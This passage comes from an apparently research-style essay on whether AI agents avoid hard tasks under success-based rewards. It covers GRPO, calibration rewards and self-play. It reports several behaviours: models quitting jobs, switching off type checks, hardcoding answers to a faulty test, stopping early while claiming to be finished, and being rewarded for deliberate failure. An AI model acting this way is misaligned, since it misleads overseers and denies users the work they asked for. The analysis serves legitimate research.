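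This protection depends on the overseer assigning the tasks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that subtracting a number that the attempt doesn't affect makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. An agent that can't choose its tasks can't favour easy ones, with or without this subtraction. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the agent can score well only by doing better than it usually does on that task.

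Repeated attempts let the overseer measure difficulty with the agent itself, which employers can't do with people. For example, a hospital can't have a surgeon operate on the same patient eight times with no memory of the earlier operations. The agent's pass rate reflects everything that affects its chances, including factors a difficulty predictor could miss, such as a memorised answer or an unfamiliar programming library. Unlike ratings based on older models, it stays current as the agent becomes more capable, even if the overseer's own models don't improve.

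Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, the group mean is typically off by about 18 percentage points. But in the first worked example, where the agent passes each task either 80% or 20% of the time, eight attempts would correctly identify a task's type about 97% of the time. That is better than the 90% labels. The agent also can't seek out the tasks that the overseer has misjudged, because those errors come from luck in the attempts.

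The measure also undervalues success on hard tasks, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). The agent learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures, so a task with a true pass rate of 5% appears to have a pass rate of at least 12.5% in any group the agent learns from. A success on that task therefore scores at most 2.65, whereas the true pass rate would give a score of 4.36.

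### What the division changes

The subtraction adjusts for difficulty, and the division changes how much each task matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the example of a group split 7–1, which has a small standard deviation, so that dividing by it inflates the scores. Bay and Yearick calculate the effect for large groups. Without the division, raising the pass rate by one percentage point counts equally on every task. With it, the improvement has a weight of

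1/√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the pass rate. This is 2 for a task that passes half the time and about 4.6 for one that passes 5% or 95% of the time. The division thus favours the hardest and the easiest tasks alike, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a reward for difficult work. An evenly split group still changes the model more than a 7–1 group does, but by a smaller margin than without the division.

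It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 tasks, representing the agent's skill at each with a single adjustable number. The average pass rate on the hardest quarter of the tasks reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) removed both the division and an adjustment for answer length when training a real model with 1 billion parameters on school maths problems. After 80 training steps, accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two runs.

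The division also cancels any extra reward for hard tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that when a group contains only two reward values, the size of the difference between them does not affect the scores. If a hard task is passed once in eight attempts, the success scores 2.65 whether the overseer sets its reward at 1 or 10.

### Where repeated attempts fail

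On many tasks, every attempt gets the same result. Bay and Yearick used records of Llama-3.1-8B attempting 215,608 maths problems 64 times each. With groups of eight attempts, the model would learn nothing from about 44% of the problems. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%. On 11.2% of the problems, the model either passed every recorded attempt or failed every one.

A model needs many attempts to learn from a task it rarely passes. If it passes 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about two thirds of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a task needs 69 attempts to provide 95% of the learning signal that an unlimited number would, compared with 11 for a task the model passes half the time. GPT-6 Astra would have learned nothing by this method from its 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős conjectures.

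The opposite problem, groups made up entirely of successes, grows with capability. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, such groups became more common as training went on. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and draws new ones, which took 3.5 times as many attempts in the simulation.

Repeated attempts are also impractical for slow or expensive work, such as long software projects. If the outcome is whether a business plan makes money after a year, the overseer has to carry out eight plans and wait a year for the results. Some tasks can't be repeated at all. An agent can't repeat a negotiation with a real customer under the same conditions, because the customer will remember the first conversation. The overseer could simulate the negotiation instead, but would then be measuring the difficulty of the simulation rather than the real task.

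The adjustment fails when the agent chooses its own tasks. Suppose a prompt lets the agent pick either of two problems, one it solves 80% of the time and one it solves 20% of the time. If half of its attempts pick each problem, the group mean is about 0.5. Before the division, attempts at the easy problem average +0.30 and attempts at the hard one average −0.30. The agent had the same advantage in the first worked example, when the overseer knew only the task's category. Here, GRPO would train the agent to pick the easy problem. Similarly, if the agent splits a job into parts and the overseer rewards the share of parts completed, attempts that cut the easy work into many small pieces will score above the group mean.

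An overseer could fix this by having the agent make eight more attempts at the problem it picked, and scoring it against those. Both problems would then give an average reward of zero. But this takes many more attempts, and the agent would learn nothing about which problems are worth picking.

Another possible fix is a bonus for picking a problem that no other attempt picked, but GRPO would weaken or cancel it. Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean is harmless only when each attempt's reward is independent of the others. An attempt that differs from the rest also makes the rest differ from it, which raises their bonuses and therefore the mean that GRPO subtracts. A bonus that compares pairs of attempts keeps only 3/7 of its intended weight with eight attempts and has no effect with two. An overseer could compensate by making a simple pairwise bonus 7/3 times as large for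 groups of eight. Gao and colleagues instead propose crediting each attempt with what it adds to the whole group's reward, which also works with two attempts.

The group mean also measures difficulty correctly only if the agent tries its hardest in every attempt. An overseer who sees only the output cannot observe effort, as in the model in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026).

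### Asking the agent

When the agent can't repeat a task, the overseer could ask it for its probability of success. The agent needs a reason to answer honestly, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide one by adding a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is the outcome (1 or 0) and c is the agent's stated confidence, the reward is

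y − (c − y)².

When the true probability of success is p, the squared error averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The agent does best by stating c = p, which earns it p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the agent still gains by getting more answers right. But p² is higher on easy tasks, so this reward wouldn't stop an agent from choosing them.

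Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the relevant passages. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%, lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on maths. The table gives averages over six maths tests and six tests in other subjects. "Plain" means training on correctness alone.

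| Model and tests | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, RLCR | AUROC, plain | AUROC, RLCR | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 47.6% | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
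| Qwen3-8B, other | 47.2% | 51.0% | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B, other | 40.5% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

RLCR improved calibration and discrimination in every row. It reduced accuracy in maths, by a lot for Llama, but raised it in other subjects for two of the three models. Outside maths, AUROC was still only 0.54 to 0.66, which matters because an overseer most needs the agent's forecast on unfamiliar work.

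Part of the problem is that models rarely state low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before this kind of training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. An agent that almost never gives a confidence as low as 30% has few chances to learn that it would have received a higher reward by doing so. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

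Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model to imitate examples whose confidence values were spread evenly over the whole range. After RLCR, calibration error on maths was 0.086, compared with 0.145 without the extra step, and AUROC was 0.86 instead of 0.82. In other subjects AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) reserve two symbols and use the model's relative probability of producing one or the other as its confidence, instead of having the model write a number. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and they can adjust it directly towards the results without using a reward.

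GRPO's division can also make the forecasts overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO to forecast chance events became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO, or with a method that compares attempts without the division, were well calibrated.

### Forecasts before the work starts

In RLCR, the agent states its confidence after answering, which is too late to set a standard for the task. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to state its confidence first. As with the 2022 value head, the target is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts, and GRPO already makes those attempts. After a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on maths alone, its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. Stating the confidence takes only about ten tokens.

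Li and colleagues also trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict from the question whether the agent would succeed. Its forecasts clustered around 50% and did little to separate successes from failures. This seems to suggest that the agent knows more about task difficulty than an overseer does, but the test is weak because the outside model was smaller than two of the three Qwen agents and learned from a fixed record while the agents kept changing.

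*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence both before and after it reasons. It trains the first forecast on the success rate across a group of attempts at the same problem, and the second on whether the answer just given was right. For a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, this cut calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks only once, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the best.

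An overseer could therefore train an agent's forecasts on tasks that take few enough resources to repeat, then ask for forecasts on tasks that take too many. These studies tested maths problems, short coding exercises and factual questions, so they don't show whether the forecasting skill would carry over to projects that take hours or days.

### When the forecast sets the standard

RLCR counts a success as 1 whatever the agent predicted. The agent's incentives change if the overseer also uses the stated confidence c as q, the standard for judging the result. The following derivation is original and doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here. Suppose the agent maximises the outcome minus c, minus k times the squared error of c:

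y − c − k(c − y)².

Its expected reward is

p − c − k(c − p)² − kp(1 − p).

Raising c slightly changes this at a rate of −1 − 2k(c − p), which is zero when

c = p − 1/(2k).

With k = 5, the agent understates its chances by 0.10. If its true probability of success is 60%, it reports 50%. The lower standard raises its score by 0.10 and the extra inaccuracy lowers it by 5 × 0.10² = 0.05, for a net gain of 0.05. An agent with less than a 10% chance would report zero. Comparing attempts at the same task doesn't remove this incentive, because attempts in which the agent reports lower confidence score better than the rest of their group until the understatement reaches 0.10.

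An understatement of 0.10 on every task makes the agent look better than it is, but doesn't by itself favour easy tasks. The overseer can also use past results to correct for the understatement, as it would for overconfidence.

Raising k to shrink the bias can make deliberate failure more rewarding than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied the RLCR reward with the Brier penalty multiplied by k. An honest agent with probability p of passing expects a reward of p − kp(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. An agent that deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence gets exactly zero, so with k = 2 it does better to fail at any task it has less than a 50% chance of passing.

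Tan and colleagues saw this happen with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On questions with some of the relevant passages missing, accuracy with k = 2 was lower than when they rewarded correctness alone, falling from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to under 10% on hard ones. Accuracy dropped to almost zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit the incentive to fail. Tan and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears when k is 1 or less.

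The conflict is worse when c also sets the standard. With k = 5, the agent's best expected reward from an honest attempt is 0.05 − 5p(1 − p), which is negative unless the agent is at least about 99% sure of success. On almost any other task, it would do better to fail deliberately and state zero confidence. As before, this incentive disappears only when k is 1 or less, but then the agent understates its chances by at least 0.50, or states zero. No single value of k produces both full effort and an accurate standard.

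The overseer can reduce the bias by giving the agent's forecast less weight in the standard. If the forecast has weight w and the overseer's own estimate has weight 1 − w, the understatement falls to w/(2k). With w = 0.2 and k = 1, it is again 0.10, and the agent never gains by failing. But the agent keeps four fifths of the advantage it would have had from choosing tasks that the overseer misjudged.

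A better solution is to separate the rewards. Li and colleagues apply the reward for accurate confidence only to the words that state the confidence, and the reward for correctness only to the answer. If an overseer subtracts c only when scoring the answer, the agent's forecasts are not rewarded for lowering the standard, and the incentive to understate largely disappears. Training the stated confidence directly to match the results, as Fan and colleagues do, should have a similar effect. But only a developer who controls the training can separate the rewards. If a customer pays for results and uses the agent's own forecast as the standard, the agent, or the company that supplies it, still has a reason to understate the agent's chances of success.

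## Do agents drop hard work when they are free to?

An agent that can tell hard tasks from easy ones gains nothing unless it acts on what it knows. Models turned down some offers in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, but their whole task was to choose which offers to accept. An August 2026 experiment tested what a model does when someone gives it a job that it is free to drop.

The model was Qwen-3-Coder-30B, which doesn't reason privately before it acts. It had to add a small file to a Python package and write a script that blocks a commit (a saved change to the project) if the code fails a type check. It then had to make a commit that passed. A type check looks for code that mixes up kinds of data, such as text and numbers, or doesn't declare which kind it uses. The package already contained type errors, and the model's instructions were to fix any that came up. The researchers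 set the number of errors at 10, 51 or 258 and ran the model 100 times at each level.

| | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that quit without committing | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Quitters that had edited nothing | 1 (2%) | 50 (78%) | 71 (93%) |
| Median steps before quitting | 56 | 20 | 17 |
| Runs that fixed the errors and committed | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that committed using a workaround | 25 | 33 | 22 |

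The rise in quitting from 58 to 76 is probably not due to chance (p is about 0.007), but it is fairly modest. The amount of work the model did before quitting changed more. With 10 errors, the model tried to repair the code first in nearly every run where it quit. With 258 errors, it quit without trying in 71 of the 100 runs.

Workarounds, such as switching off the check, did not clearly become more common as the errors increased. But with 100 runs per level, the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 percentage points.

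### Partial credit

The researchers then added a note about grading to the 258-error job. Without a note, 2 runs in 100 began a repair that the type checker confirmed. The figure was 1 in 100 when the note said that grading was all-or-nothing, and 41 in 100 when it said that the score would be the share of errors fixed. There were 12 workarounds under each kind of grading.

None of the partial-credit runs finished the job. One run's score of 0.996, based on a single reported error, is probably much too high. That error was a syntax error, which normally makes the type checker stop before it reports any others, and according to the model's closing message, other type errors remained.

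An agent trying to maximise its reward would behave roughly this way. Each run had a limit of 100 steps, which the researchers considered too few to fix 258 errors, so trying would earn nothing under all-or-nothing grading but something under partial credit. However, there is no sign that the model reasoned this way. It mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 partial-credit runs, and it received no actual reward.

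The job came from an earlier post, *Why do models task game?*, about models that appear to complete a task without doing so. In that post, DeepSeek v4 Pro had the same 258 errors to fix and left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, a much better result than Qwen's. DeepSeek is more capable and can reason before acting, but the instructions also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

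Partial credit also mattered in that post. DeepSeek had to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, but one of the six tests was wrong, so an honest solution could pass only five. DeepSeek was much more likely to write special code for the faulty test when passing five earned nothing than when it earned partial credit, though the amount of partial credit made little difference. Giving the model a way to ask the user a question cut this kind of cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%. This is the closest thing here to evidence on handing work back. It is encouraging, but the model faced a broken test rather than a task that was merely hard.

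Models don't always give up on hard work. In another task from the post, models had to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds, and most succeeded about one time in three. When DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash were just short of the target, the researchers told them the work was no longer needed, but both often carried on. The post leaves open when models really try and whether they try less at tasks they are averse to.

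### Why quitting may not be cream-skimming

Qwen's behaviour resembles that of welfare-to-work providers who accept hard-to-place clients and then neglect them. But an agent needs private knowledge to beat a risk-adjusted score, and Qwen was reacting to an error count that anyone could get by running the type checker. An overseer who had seen a few earlier results would know that the model almost never succeeds with 258 errors and would set q close to zero. Quitting didn't improve the model's record either, because an unfinished job counts as a failure and there was no easier job to take instead.

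The model could still have led an overseer to count a failure as a success. In one run, it treated the blocked commit as proof that its script worked and reported the job as done. Believing that report would be a mistake about the result, not about how hard the job was, and the overseer could correct it by running the check.

The experiment also can't separate the error count from difficulty, because the repairs grew by about one line per error. Researchers could separate them by planting 258 errors that a single edit fixes. If the model still quit, it would be reacting to the number of errors. They could also test whether the model has private knowledge of difficulty by giving it jobs with equal error counts but different completion rates, and checking whether it quits more often on those it would have failed.

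These results all come from one model without private reasoning. The step limit can't explain why runs with 258 errors typically quit after only 17 steps, so it is less of a problem than it seems. But 18 of the partial-credit runs ran out of steps in the middle of a repair, and it is impossible to say how many of the partial-credit runs would have finished without the limit.

### Stopping early on large jobs

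Ryan Greenblatt described a similar pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large jobs with loose instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often stopped early and said they had finished. They tended to skip parts that were harder or that they were more likely to get wrong, particularly if a program couldn't easily check them. This is one researcher's observation, not an experiment, and much of the work was unusually hard or difficult to check.

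In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one operation while another runs. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed.

This is closer to cream-skimming than the type-error experiment is. Within a large job, the agent decides which parts to do, and the overseer may not know which parts were hard or even that some are missing. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a related result in a theoretical model, where an agent with limited effort puts too little into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover.

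But some of the early stopping may be a habit that depends on the length of the work rather than its difficulty. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and usually stopped later.

The missing parts were also poorly hidden. When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Splitting jobs into smaller tasks and having another model look for missing work mostly solved the problem, but made the work slower and more bloated. The reviewing model also sometimes wrongly accepted the first model's account.

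Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear, with more confidence about early stopping than about overselling. Both forecasts apply to jobs that are as hard for the new models as these were for the old ones. This condition matters for measuring any trend because models may mainly cut corners near the limit of their ability. If so, more capable models will cut fewer corners on a fixed set of jobs, even if they cut just as many on the jobs that are hard for them.

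### Choosing between tasks

Quitting is a crude choice because the model has nothing else to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead gave 20 models two tasks at a time and had them do the one they picked. In one experiment, both tasks were of the same kind, but one was twice as long. The tasks included tedious ones, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and creative ones, such as writing crossword clues.

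Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length. The difference grew with capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that don't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses the same method, describes tedium as the largest known preference in this area of research.

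So more capable models may be choosier, but this isn't evidence that they avoid tasks they expect to fail. Sorting 80 words is dull rather than hard, and nothing depended on whether a model got the answers right. Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Task Preferences* summarizes tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview with 3,600 invented tasks. The model's choices correlated with difficulty more than those of any other model tested, and it preferred complex tasks that let it explore independently. A model like that might neglect easy, boring work before hard work, at least until someone rewarded it for its success rate.

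An overseer could also use one model's choices to partly predict what another will avoid. When Wang and colleagues had models choose which questions to answer, two models' rankings of question types typically had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks, such as work in finance or real estate. Predictions would therefore be less accurate for these tasks, which are closer to what agents do for pay.

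### Models that write their own problems

Some training methods give a model much more control over difficulty by having it write its own problems. A proposer writes them and a solver attempts them, and one model can play both roles. If the proposer received the same reward as the solver, it would do best by writing trivial problems.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by changing the proposer's reward. The solver attempts each problem several times and succeeds in a share s of its attempts. The proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing if the solver always fails. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) lists a common alternative, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

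| Successes in eight attempts | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that their reward is highest for moderately difficult problems. The table seems to contradict this, since the proposer earns most from a problem that the solver gets right only once. But the solver will often fail such a hard problem every time, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's expected reward with eight attempts is

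(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the best value of p falls to about 6%. Measuring difficulty more precisely therefore pushes the proposer towards harder problems.

As in GRPO, the overseer measures difficulty by running the solver, so the proposer can't pass off an easy problem as a hard one. It can still write problems that are hard for useless reasons. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in long training runs on computer-checkable mathematical proofs. They used a similar reward, which was also zero for the easiest 30% of problems in each batch. Eventually, in over 80% of the proposer's problems, the solver had to prove a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the problems the researchers wanted solved. The statements to prove also became nearly ten times as long as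 in those problems.

Adding a model to judge whether each problem was clear and relevant prevented this. It also raised the estimated share of target problems the solver would eventually solve from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given how much the problems changed.

Proposers can also produce problems that have no definite answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a model to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote. When they kept only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried when they kept every program. Without the filter, even a solver graded against the true output had to learn from programs whose output depended on things like random ordering.

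In *Evolve on Graph* (2026), a proposer that was rewarded most when the solver did worst was also rewarded when the solver's answers were merely cut off. With this reward, the solver's final accuracy on multi-step questions was about 8 percentage points lower than with a reward that favoured intermediate difficulty. It was about 14 points lower when the researchers stopped training the proposer, because the solver stayed on simple questions.

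These failures are nearly the opposite of cream-skimming, as we would expect when the proposer's reward rises with difficulty. A drift towards easy work is more likely where nobody can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers in such areas tend to favour clean, familiar tasks, but leaves the problem to future research. None of these experiments rewarded a proposer for the solver's success, so they don't show how quickly such a proposer would turn to easy problems, or whether a more capable one would do so sooner.

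### Agents paid per resolved case

Some companies charge for AI customer-service agents per resolved case, much as the Dutch government paid firms only for job placements. Nobody seems to have published data on whether these agents pass hard cases to human staff to improve their results, or whether how customers pay affects this, so for now we can only reason from the incentives.

Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are easy and the agent resolves 90% of them, while the other 40 are hard and it resolves 30% of those. If it attempts everything, it resolves 66. If it attempts only the easy ones, it resolves 54, but its success rate on the cases it attempts rises from 66% to 90%.

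If the supplier earns $1 per resolved case and a hard case brings in $0.30 on average, the case is worth attempting at $0.20 per attempt but not at $0.40. Payment per resolved case discourages the supplier only from taking cases that cost more than they bring in. But a supplier that advertises its success rate has a reason to hand over hard cases even when they are profitable.

Handing over hard cases also distorts comparisons with people. If human staff receive the 40 hard cases and resolve 60% of them, they look much worse than an agent with a 90% success rate, even though they are twice as good as the agent at the cases it avoided.

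A customer could test for this by having the agent attempt a random sample of the cases it wanted to hand over. An outside model could rate the difficulty of every case from its first message. If the agent did worse on the sample than on other cases with the same rating, it would know something about difficulty that the ratings don't capture. The customer could then compare how often the agent hands over cases before and after a change in the payment scheme, to see whether it uses that knowledge to improve its results.
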